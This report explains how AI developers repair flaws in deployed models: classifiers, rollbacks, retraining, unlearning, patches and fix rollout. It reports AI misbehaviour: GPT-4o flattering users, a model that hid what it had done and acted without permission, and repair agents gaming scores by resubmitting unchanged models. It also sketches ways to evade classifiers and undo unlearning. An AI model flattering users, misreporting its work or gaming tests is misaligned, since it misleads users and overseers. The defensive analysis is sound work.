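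The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's argument, against Google's position, that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. But it measured how many examples a repair needs, not how many hours it takes. The researchers also fixed the altered attacks in advance, whereas a real attacker could keep trying new ones against the updated classifier. The false positive rate may also be lower than it would be on other data, because the harmless requests in both the training and the test came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues note that Llama Guard 2 had probably not trained on WildChat before, so some of the benefit may have come from adapting to that dataset.

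They also say that rapid response is better suited to misuse that requires a long series of answers than to misuse where a single answer could do great damage.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long retraining a classifier takes. Its new classifier for the Amazon jailbreak was ready within 18 days of the model's suspension. A later update to reduce false positives in biology took longer. Anthropic had released the model with almost all biology queries blocked, then spent "several weeks" rewriting the classifier's rules to allow harmless uses. It consulted experts, made new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the update of 7 August reduced blocked biology queries by about 85%.

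Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but it makes sense that the biology update took longer. A developer can stop one technique by blocking anything that looks similar and accepting some mistakes. To restore access for doctors and students, it has to work out which blocked requests are safe.

A developer can also reduce false positives by changing which requests it allows. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's newest cybersecurity safeguards block 60% fewer harmless requests, and attributes part of the drop to a decision to let users look for software vulnerabilities.

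### Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Both updates changed classifiers that Anthropic had trained before release. The design comes from Sharma and colleagues, who start from a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of the topics a model may and may not help with. The chemical weapons version, for example, permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then writes thousands of training examples of both kinds. If a new danger appears, the developer can edit the list and generate new examples. One classifier reads the user's request, and another reads the answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through.

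The researchers tested two versions. For the first, they invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people actively took part, working an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product.

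The second version covered only chemical weapons and was much more practical. It reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while refusals of real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. However, it was tested with automated attacks, and nobody spent thousands of hours looking for its particular weaknesses. The evidence from human attackers therefore applies to the first version, which was too strict to use. The 0.38-point increase was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and it was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

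A programming error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens, or pieces of words, after the classifier had flagged the answer. The report that revealed this seemed at first to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had made the right decision and the fault was in the software that acts on it.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* two general ways past the older design. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the request. For the next generation, the researchers replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which reads the request and the answer together. It detected disguised answers more easily but needed about 50% more computing than the old pair of classifiers.

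They then reduced the compute needed by checking traffic in two stages. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on the signals inside the guarded model as it writes. The model has already produced these signals, so reading them takes almost no extra compute. The probe checks all traffic and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a full classifier, and the system combines the two scores. The table compares four designs. A serious flaw here is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

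| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Serious flaws per million attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The final version needs about a fortieth of the computing that the exchange classifier needs, so a developer has much less reason to leave some traffic unchecked. It also reduces false positives by about a third, from the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design to 0.05%. They compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025 instead, which makes the improvement look larger. The final version refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones.

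The final version is probably more secure, but the evidence is also fairly thin because it rests on a single serious flaw in about 198,000 attempts. If the final version were no better than the older design, the expected number of flaws in that many attempts would be 3.7, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 12%. None of the paid testers found a universal jailbreak for it. Experts outside the bounty programme found some for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

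Even a classifier that attackers can get past may reduce the harm they do, because disguising requests and answers to evade it makes the model perform worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such methods to a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The gap between the two scores suggests that some disguises reduce performance less than others, and attackers are likely to look for those.

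### Sending requests to a weaker model

The system can pass a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. At the relaunch in July 2026, blocked requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and by August blocked biology requests went to Opus 5. Users whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake still get an answer, while attackers get no more than the weaker model can provide.

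This makes false positives less disruptive, so the developer can tolerate more of them. Anthropic says it could release Fable 5 when it did because it began with a very broad biology classifier, and that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. A developer that already has a suitable classifier and a second model could set up the same arrangement for a newly discovered flaw fairly quickly, but one without a classifier would have to build and test it first.

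People whose legitimate work resembles the misuse lose the most. After the August update, questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The weaker model can also have flaws. Sending questions to it limits what an attacker can learn only if it lacks the dangerous ability or has safeguards that work.

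Developers also have to decide whether to tell users. At first, Anthropic restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. The company later made the restriction visible, apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

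One reason to keep a restriction secret is that attackers who see a block know their attempt has failed and can try something else. But users who don't know about the restriction may assume a poor answer is the best the model can do. They also can't report false positives, which the developer needs to hear about to improve the classifier.

### Why the cause stays in the weights

None of these repairs changes what the model has learned. Sharma and colleagues tested the same Claude model with and without classifiers. The classifiers stopped over 95% of the attacks, but 86% would have succeeded again if the classifiers had been switched off. Grok's new instructions no longer encouraged it to match the tone of extremists, but the model could still write like them. The Gemini case is less clear because Google blamed its tuning without saying how much of the problem was in the weights, but pausing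 the feature did not correct the problem.

A classifier only has to recognise dangerous material, and the developer can retrain it without changing how the main model answers everything else. The alternative is to train the main model itself to refuse each new attack. Sharma and colleagues tried this in early experiments and found that the refusals did not reliably carry over to other settings. For instance, a model might learn to refuse a harmful request in ordinary text but not in computer code.

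The developer then has to maintain the classifier for as long as the model is available. The 2026 design adds some work whenever a new model comes out, because its probe reads the internal signals of one model. The probe for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would probably need retraining before it could protect a successor, even if the successor had the same flaw.

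## Replacing or retraining the model

To change what the model itself does, a developer has to change its weights. The fastest way is a rollback, which replaces the deployed version with an earlier one. This requires no training because the earlier weights already exist. Retraining creates new weights, which takes longer and can introduce new flaws.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI tried to curb GPT-4o's flattery of users with a new system prompt, and the next day it rolled back the update that had caused the flattery. Engineers spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Chief executive Sam Altman posted on 29 April that all free users were back on the earlier version and that paying users would follow (quoted in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*, 2025).

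Favourable results persuaded OpenAI to release the update, but none of the tests it required before a launch measured flattery, and its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. The people in its small trial liked the new version, but that may have been because it flattered them.

Some expert testers had doubts before the launch, but accounts differ on how specific these were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, the technical term for this kind of flattery, during hands-on testing. For the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the update's sycophancy before its release.

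In its first account, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised changes to its training and system prompts. Its second account, on 2 May, dealt more with how it approves updates. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small ones. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so such a test was clearly feasible. These measures should catch more bad updates before release, but they would not have made the rollback faster.

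### When the earlier version has the flaw too

The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI employees called the April update HH and the version before it, from late March, GG. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman complaining about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which would include GG. OpenAI could have gone back further, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it did not want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding.

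ChatGPT's default model remained sycophantic until August, when OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less likely to validate whatever users told it. The rollback removed the worst version within days, but the underlying sycophancy lasted at least three more months. Altman and other executives had received the first strange emails from users in March. The investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in this period, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. It does not identify which version each person was using, so these cases don't show how much harm a longer rollback would have prevented.

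Rolling back to an earlier version works best for a flaw introduced by a recent update. If a jailbreak exploits a weakness that all of a developer's models share, it will probably work on the earlier version too. The developer may also have retired that version, or may have too few servers ready to run it for everyone. Rolling back can also reopen other flaws fixed since then.

### Retraining, step by step

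If no earlier version is good enough, the developer has to retrain the model. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an unusually detailed example. It describes how the company taught ChatGPT's default model to respond better to users who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the retrained model's release to 3 October 2025, 49 days after the version OpenAI compared it with. The work probably took longer than 49 days, because OpenAI's head of safety systems was already telling colleagues in June what his team was doing for vulnerable users.

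The developer first has to reproduce the flaw and measure how often it occurs, which is hard when it appears only in unusual conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample would need about ten million messages to contain 1,000 such messages. The company therefore wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers and built test sets from conversations in which the model was likely to fail.

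The next step is to gather examples and decide what the model should have said. More than 170 clinicians helped with the mental health update, some by writing ideal answers and others by rating the model's. Their agreement on which answers were acceptable ranged from 71% to 77%, which limits how precisely anyone can tell whether the flaw is fixed.

Software can do some of this work. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour, proposes an explanation and writes new prompts to test it. Over ten rounds, the agent produces 50 to 60 kinds of prompt, each with 20 harmful examples and 20 harmless ones. It sets aside about a tenth of these kinds, typically those least like the rest, to test whether the repair works on prompts outside the training data.

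Training can be the shortest step, at least for small models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) allowed about 30 minutes on one processor for each attempted repair. Developers usually make many attempts because they can't know in advance which examples and settings will work.

After each attempt, the developer checks whether the model has become worse in other ways. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training settings that suited one small model cut another's score on a general knowledge test from 46% to 12%. Large developers face milder versions of this problem. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. The model gave up on tasks less readily than its predecessor, but it was less honest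 about what it had done and more likely to act without the user's permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between avoiding laziness and staying within the scope of a task.

The developer then releases the new model in stages, typically to a small share of users before everyone else. The table shows how long each step took in cases where this information is public.

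| Step | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise and diagnose the flaw | GPT-4o flattery | 2 days to recognise; 5 more to publish a provisional cause |
| Define good answers and gather examples | OpenAI's mental health update | Up to "a few months", overlapping with later steps |
| Train one candidate | Small models in research | 30 minutes to about 2 hours |
| Check for regressions | OpenAI's tests before a launch | Not published |
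| Release to everyone | GPT-4o update | About 2 days |

These figures come from different models and flaws, so adding them up would not give a reliable total. Still, most of the time appears to go into deciding what the model should do, collecting examples and checking the result.

OpenAI reported large improvements from the mental health update. The automated scores below are the share of answers to difficult test conversations that fully met the company's guidelines.

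| Area | Previous GPT-5 | Retrained GPT-5 | Estimated fall in bad answers in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 27% | 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% |

In the first row, bad answers fell from 73% to 8% on the test, a reduction of almost nine-tenths, but OpenAI estimates that they fell by only about two-thirds in real use. OpenAI warns that its test conversations are harder than typical ones, so the two measures need not match. All of these figures are the company's own. It had also added other safeguards in the same period, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, so retraining may not account for all of the improvement. If the estimates are right, about a third of the bad answers in the first two areas remained afterward.

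### Changing one behaviour and keeping the rest

The simplest form of retraining is fine-tuning on corrected answers. The developer pairs each problem prompt with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. To protect everything else, the training can penalise changes in how the model responds to ordinary requests. A typical objective adds the two together, and training looks for weights that make the total as small as possible:

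*F* + *λD*

*F* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives the corrected answer. *D* measures how far the model's answers to ordinary requests have moved from those of the original model, and *λ* sets the weight given to *D*. Developers often use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for *D*. To calculate it, they multiply the original probability of each possible answer by the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one, then add up the results.

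Suppose retraining raises the probability of a corrected answer from 0.2 to 0.9, but also makes the model refuse a harmless request 10% of the time instead of 2%. *F* falls from 1.61 to 0.11, an improvement of 1.50. *D* rises from zero to

0.02 × ln(0.02/0.10) + 0.98 × ln(0.98/0.90) ≈ 0.051

If *λ* is 10, the penalty is 0.51 and the total still falls, so training would favour the change. If *λ* is 50, the penalty is 2.56 and the total rises, so training would favour a repair that affects the harmless request less. The developer has to choose *λ*, and a value high enough to protect every harmless request may leave the flaw in place.

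Zhang and colleagues protect other behaviour by mixing the model's own earlier answers to ordinary requests into the training data. They aimed for a failure rate below 5%, a loss of no more than 1% on general tests, and as few false positives as possible. They came close to these targets for sycophancy on Qwen 2.5, a small open-weight model. The retrained model failed on 5.3% of the prompts that the agent had kept out of training, which came from the same process as the training data, and its score on a general knowledge test barely changed. But on a sycophancy test by other researchers, the failure rate fell only from 68% to 42%.

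It worked less well on Meta's Llama 3.1, the model whose general knowledge had collapsed under the wrong settings. To prevent another collapse, the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training, and the sycophancy failure rate then fell by only a little over two percentage points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers add safety examples to a model's general training instead of retraining a finished model. This might protect its other abilities better, but the fix would have to wait for the next major version.

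Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompt. It compares how much more likely the good answer has become than it was in the original model with the same change for the bad answer. If *r* is the logarithm of the first ratio minus the logarithm of the second, the quantity to minimise is

−ln *σ*(*βr*)

where *σ* is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Before training, *r* is 0 and the expression equals 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the good answer and halves that of the bad one, *r* is about 1.39. With *β* at 0.1, the expression falls only to 0.63, so there is still a lot to gain by moving further from the original model. With *β* at 0.7, it falls to 0.32. A higher *β* therefore tends to keep the repaired model closer to the original.

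Fine-tuning on known examples may not protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet. In adversarial training, the developer searches for prompts that still break the retrained model, writes corrected answers to them and trains it again. Each round delays the fix, and the developer has to decide when to stop. Zhang and colleagues' agent does part of this, using the results of earlier prompts to choose later ones, but it finishes searching before training starts. They compared it with a simpler method that generated a large batch of prompts in advance and trained on those that got the worst answers. The model trained with the simpler method still failed on 19% of one set of jailbreak prompts that combined several tricks.

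### Unlearning and weight editing

A model trained to refuse questions about dangerous pathogens may still contain the information needed to answer them. Unlearning aims to remove that information. One common approach runs training in reverse on the dangerous material, so that the model gets worse at predicting it, while ordinary training on other material limits the damage to the model's other abilities. Another, called RMU, disrupts the internal signals that the dangerous material produces in the model.

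To check whether the knowledge is gone, researchers train the model a little more, and the knowledge usually comes back. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had apparently removed. Ten unrelated examples can't teach a model biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. In another test, researchers altered the model's internal signals without changing its weights, and its accuracy on questions about hazardous biology returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before the unlearning.

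The survey *SoK* (2025) also concludes that existing methods tend to hide knowledge. It cites an experiment in which researchers recovered 54% of the supposedly forgotten material through specially constructed prompts alone. However, recovery does not always prove that the knowledge survived, because, according to the survey, one powerful kind of attack can make a model produce material it has never seen.

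Newer methods have similar problems. In an automated evaluation on a standard unlearning test, *BLADE* (2026) scored 0.97 out of 1 for forgetting the right material while keeping the rest, and the next best method scored 0.83. Both did worse after researchers retrained the model once on the material it was supposed to have forgotten. A developer that checked the score only right after the repair would have missed this weakness.

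Two studies from May 2026 report more durable results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* argues that most methods change the strongest patterns in the model's internal signals, which further training easily restores. Its method changes weaker patterns, and in tests on cybersecurity and biology, less knowledge returned after further training. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* found that its own method resisted retraining better than three common ones, but not as well as a model trained from scratch without the material. Training from scratch is the most convincing way to remove knowledge, but for a large model it is far too slow and expensive for most repairs.

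Weight editing changes a model's weights by a calculated amount, without the many small adjustments of ordinary training. A developer can store the change and apply it again later. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested this with an unlearning method called K-FADE. After 200 steps of further training, with eight examples per step, the model recovered nearly all of its performance on the hazardous biology questions. None of the methods in the study withstood this further training. Adding the stored change to the weights again restored some of the unlearning, and restored more for K-FADE than for the other methods.

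This is an easy way for a developer that hosts its own model to maintain a repair. Outsiders can't retrain the weights, except perhaps through a paid fine-tuning service, and the developer can then reapply the repair before it returns the customer's version. The method doesn't protect an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can retrain it without reapplying the repair. A hosted model can still lose a repair by accident, since *SoK* reports that harmless fine-tuning can also restore removed knowledge. The developer may not notice unless it tests for the old flaw after each update.

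### Small repairs sent separately

Some companies run another developer's model on their own computers and may not want to replace the whole model to fix one flaw. Arif and colleagues propose a learned prefix that is meant to be small enough to send to these companies separately. The company's system places the prefix, which consists of 50 artificial tokens, before every request, and the model's weights don't change.

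To make a patch, the vendor needs a second model that behaves more safely. The vendor first trains the prefix so that the flawed model imitates the safer model's answers, then refines it with DPO, using the safer model's answers as good examples and the flawed model's as bad ones. The two models can come from different families, and the vendor needs only the safer one's answers. But the vendor can't make a patch this way if no available model handles the problem well.

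Training a prefix as a patch against toxic language took 1.7 hours and reduced toxicity by 69%. LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of additional weights inside the model, took 2 to 2.3 hours and reduced toxicity by 69% to 73%. The prefix slowed the model's answers by 2.5%, compared with more than 22% for LoRA. These results suggest that a vendor could produce a patch within a day if it already had a safer model and good tests, although the experiments used small models and known kinds of harm.

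Separate repairs did not combine well. When Arif and colleagues averaged a toxicity patch with a gender bias patch, the model produced toxic text for every prompt in the test, the same rate as with no patch. The toxicity patch alone reduced this to 43%. Placing one patch after the other gave 83%, even when the second round of training included some toxicity examples. The best compromise was to train one patch on both problems in turn, which gave 58%. The paper nevertheless concludes that joining patches one after the other works for multiple risks, which is hard to reconcile with the 83%. Software vendors can usually release two small patches for unrelated bugs and expect both to work, but a developer using prefixes like these would have to retrain and retest the combination each time it added a repair.

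### Automated repair research

Finding an effective training method has usually required skilled researchers and repeated experiments. Chen and colleagues, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, gave this job to teams of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. Each team had up to 48 hours to fix one problem in a small open-weight model. The ten problems were sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task measures success) and concealing uncertainty.

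Four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then proposed methods, trained the model and compared results. A separate program scored each attempt on three to five tests. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests. Any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions was disqualified, whatever its safety score.

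A repair's score on each test was the share of the gap it closed between the original model's result and a perfect one. A repair that raised a model's result from 40% to 70% closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which for three tests is the cube root of the scores' product. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third would score 43%, compared with 63% under an ordinary average. This made it hard to get a high score by fixing only the easiest form of a problem.

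The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. They still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, for all ten problems, improved results on a test the agents had never seen. When the agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Developers who train a model against one example of a jailbreak until it stops working may therefore leave the model open to other jailbreaks.

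Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Running five agents for that long would cost roughly $130, at about $4 an hour each, excluding processors. Eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

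The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The humans could not see their results and try again, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. In three of the seven problems, no human idea both improved safety and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents had little to beat. For deception, in Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%, but the human figure is an average of six proposals, and the best of them came much closer to the agents' result. Chen and colleagues accept that the comparison is not direct and suggest that people could refine the methods the agents find. But giving the agents a human idea as a starting point did not improve their results.

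They also tested the approach on a much larger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same audit that produced these scores, whereas Anthropic's training had to cover many problems outside it, so the scores probably make the automated repair look closer to Anthropic's training than it was.

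A monitoring system detected the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the winning methods came from a cheating attempt. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that automated research could also contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, particularly in work that is hard to judge. Chen and colleagues chose problems with existing tests partly to avoid this. Their paper first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures.

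For those failures, the search for a training method might now take days, but the total repair time would fall by a smaller proportion. Suppose a developer needs 25 days to define a problem and build tests for it, 15 to find and train a solution, and 20 to check and release the new model. Reducing the middle stage to 60 hours (2.5 days) would shorten the repair from 60 days to 47.5. Automation would help least with an unfamiliar flaw. When OpenAI realised in April 2025 that GPT-4o had become sycophantic, it had no launch test for the problem, so a team of agents would have needed such a test before it could start on a fix.

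## Getting a fix to every copy of a model

After testing a fix, a developer has to get it to every running copy of the flawed model. A popular model runs in many places, including on other companies' computers. The developer can repair the copies it controls within hours or days, but it cannot reach some of the others.

### Where the copies run

Anthropic spreads Claude across tens of chips or more because a large model doesn't fit on one. It uses three families of chips, and each needs its own adjustments to the code that runs the model. Claude runs on Anthropic's own platform and on the cloud platforms Bedrock and Vertex AI. A business customer may also have chosen to stay on an older version. The developer of an open-weight model also has to consider the copies on the computers of anyone who downloaded it.

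| Copy | Who applies a fix | What can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | Checks on each kind of chip; gradual release |
| Cloud platform | The developer, with the platform | A separate rollout |
| Snapshot a customer has chosen to keep | The customer, by switching to a newer one | The customer's own testing |
| Downloaded weights | Whoever runs the copy | Nobody has to do it |

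Developers can fix a centrally hosted model without waiting for users to install an update, which is the slowest part of an ordinary software repair. According to Tenable, it takes 36 days to patch half of all affected Windows machines, whereas ChatGPT users don't have to install anything. But central hosting spreads mistakes as quickly as fixes. The flattering version of GPT-4o reached all ChatGPT users in about two days, and they could not delay the update as a cautious company might delay a new version of Windows.

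### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's account of three serving faults in August and September 2025 shows how a fix reaches the copies of a model. The faults affected quality rather than safety, but their repair dates are public.

The first was the routing error. The second, a wrong setting on servers with Google's chips, caused the stray Thai and Chinese characters and sometimes led to obvious syntax errors in code. The third was in the software that chooses each token as Claude writes.

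| | Routing error | Output corruption | Token selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | 5 August | 25 August | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both) |
| Models affected | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Haiku 3.5; possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |
| Platforms affected | Anthropic's own, Bedrock and Vertex AI | Anthropic's own | Anthropic's own |
| Share of requests | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | Not published | Not published |
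| Fixed | Deployed 4 September; complete on Anthropic's platform and Vertex AI by 16 September, on Bedrock by 18 September | 2 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5; 12 September for Opus 3 |

Anthropic's written account doesn't give a separate discovery date for each fault.

The routing fix took 14 days to reach every copy, almost a third of the 44-day exposure window. Anthropic doesn't explain why the rollout took up to 12 days even on its own platform. Checking the change on each platform probably took some of that time. Anthropic may also have had little reason to hurry on Bedrock and Vertex AI, where the error affected few requests.

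Anthropic fixed the other two faults with rollbacks. Neither had spread to Bedrock or Vertex AI, but Anthropic rolled back the token-selection code at different times for different models. Engineers first saw the problem in Haiku 3.5. They later noticed complaints about Opus 3 that fitted the same fault, and rolled back the code for that model eight days after Haiku. They could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

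Customers following Anthropic's public updates would have had trouble telling when the repair was finished. On 12 September, three days after describing the problems as resolved, Anthropic added to its status page that one of them also affected Opus 3. Ten minutes later, it wrote that it had deployed mitigations for every cause and saw no ongoing issues. It closed the incident on 17 September.

### Why the faults were hard to find

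For most of the time the routing error affected users, no fix existed. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety tests on a change, has engineers try it, and releases it to a small "canary" group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still gets the test question right.

A fault that touches few requests is also hard to see in overall figures. Suppose 5% of answers are bad on an ordinary day, and a fault doubles this to 10% for the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, as the routing error did at first, the overall rate of bad answers rises from 5% to 5.04%. By a standard rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *δ* between two groups of requests takes about

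16*p*(1 − *p*)/*δ*²

requests in each group, where *p* is the ordinary rate of bad answers. With these numbers, the developer would have to judge about 4.8 million answers in each group. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the overall rate would be 5.8%, and about 12,000 answers in each group would be enough. This is one reason a small canary group can miss a fault that becomes obvious when it spreads.

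Users' experiences also seemed to contradict each other. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests usually went to the same server as the first, so some people got one poor answer after another while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Because the three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints did not point to a single cause. When complaints surged on 29 August, engineers did not immediately suspect that day's routine change to how traffic was balanced.

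The token-selection fault had a longer history. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the most likely ones. The chips that share this work must identify the same token as most likely, but some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones. For example, 0.3012 and 0.3009 round to the same value in the 16-bit format Anthropic used but remain different in 32 bits. Because of such mismatches, the most likely token was sometimes excluded from the selection.

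Anthropic had found one form of this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 it corrected the underlying mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also kept another bug from showing, in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens that sometimes gave completely wrong results. This bug was in a compiler, the software that translates Anthropic's code into instructions for Google's chips, so fully fixing it also required work by the compiler's engineers. Rather than wait for them, Anthropic replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation that was slightly less efficient. It warned that some customers might need to adjust their settings because the corrected version could choose slightly different tokens.

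The company said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems customers use. That should shorten the time before a repair starts, though it would do less to shorten the two-week rollout.

### Snapshots and retirement

Many companies that build products on a model don't want it to change without warning. A hospital that has tested a tool for summarising patients' notes, for example, may have to repeat the tests whenever the tool's model changes. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore offer snapshots, fixed versions whose names usually include a date, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". A customer can request a snapshot by its full name, or use a general name that the developer redirects to newer versions.

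A customer using that August 2024 snapshot would not have received the flattering GPT-4o of April 2025. But a snapshot also keeps its flaws. If a developer repairs a model by retraining it, the corrected weights become a new snapshot, and customers on the old one get the repair only when they switch. They have to learn of the new snapshot, test it in their product and perhaps rewrite their prompts, so even a careful customer may take weeks.

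Customers eventually have to switch because developers retire old snapshots, and requests to a retired snapshot fail. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before it retired a publicly released model, and it often gave more. On 30 June 2025 it announced that it would retire Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, 189 days later. OpenAI gave customers three months to stop using the preview version of GPT-4.5, from 14 April to 14 July 2025. Cloud platforms can set their own dates for the models they offer. These notice periods give customers time to prepare a replacement and do not set a deadline for developers to act on a dangerous flaw.

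A long notice period can leave a lot of traffic on the flawed version. Suppose 40% of a service's traffic still goes to an old snapshot when the corrected one appears, and half of what remains moves over every 60 days. If the developer retires the old snapshot after 180 days, it will have handled the equivalent of 30 days of the entire service's traffic in that time. Retiring it after 60 days would reduce that to 17 days. A shorter notice period would reduce the exposure, but some customers would have to switch before they had finished testing.

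The developer can still update the safeguards around a snapshot that it hosts, because the classifiers, account limits and serving software are separate from the frozen weights. During the 2025 faults, for example, a server change accidentally altered Sonnet 4's answers while its weights stayed the same. In the example above, a new classifier that blocked 95% of the harmful uses on the old snapshot would reduce the harm over 180 days to what the unprotected service would allow in about a day and a half.

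Some mitigations don't carry over so easily. An edit to ChatGPT's system prompt doesn't reach companies that build their own products on the model, because they usually write their own prompts. A classifier is a poor remedy for a flaw such as flattery, which doesn't depend on a forbidden topic. A stricter classifier can also block harmless requests that a customer's product used to handle, even though the customer chose a snapshot to avoid unexpected changes.

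### The LiteLLM patch

Some of the software around a model runs on the customer's own computers, and developers distribute fixes for it as they do for other software. LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway, a program that passes requests from a company's systems to models from many developers. It often holds the company's passwords and keys for those developers' services, so an attacker who takes over the gateway can use the models at the company's expense or attack its other systems.

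In spring 2026 LiteLLM's maintainers fixed a flaw that let anyone with a valid key to the gateway run commands on the server, even if the key had few permissions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-42271 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw affected versions from 1.74.2 until the fix in 1.83.7 and had a CVSS severity score of 8.7. The entry appeared on 8 May, 13 days after the date of the advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2026-42271* (2026), which would have delayed any organisation that relied only on the government database.

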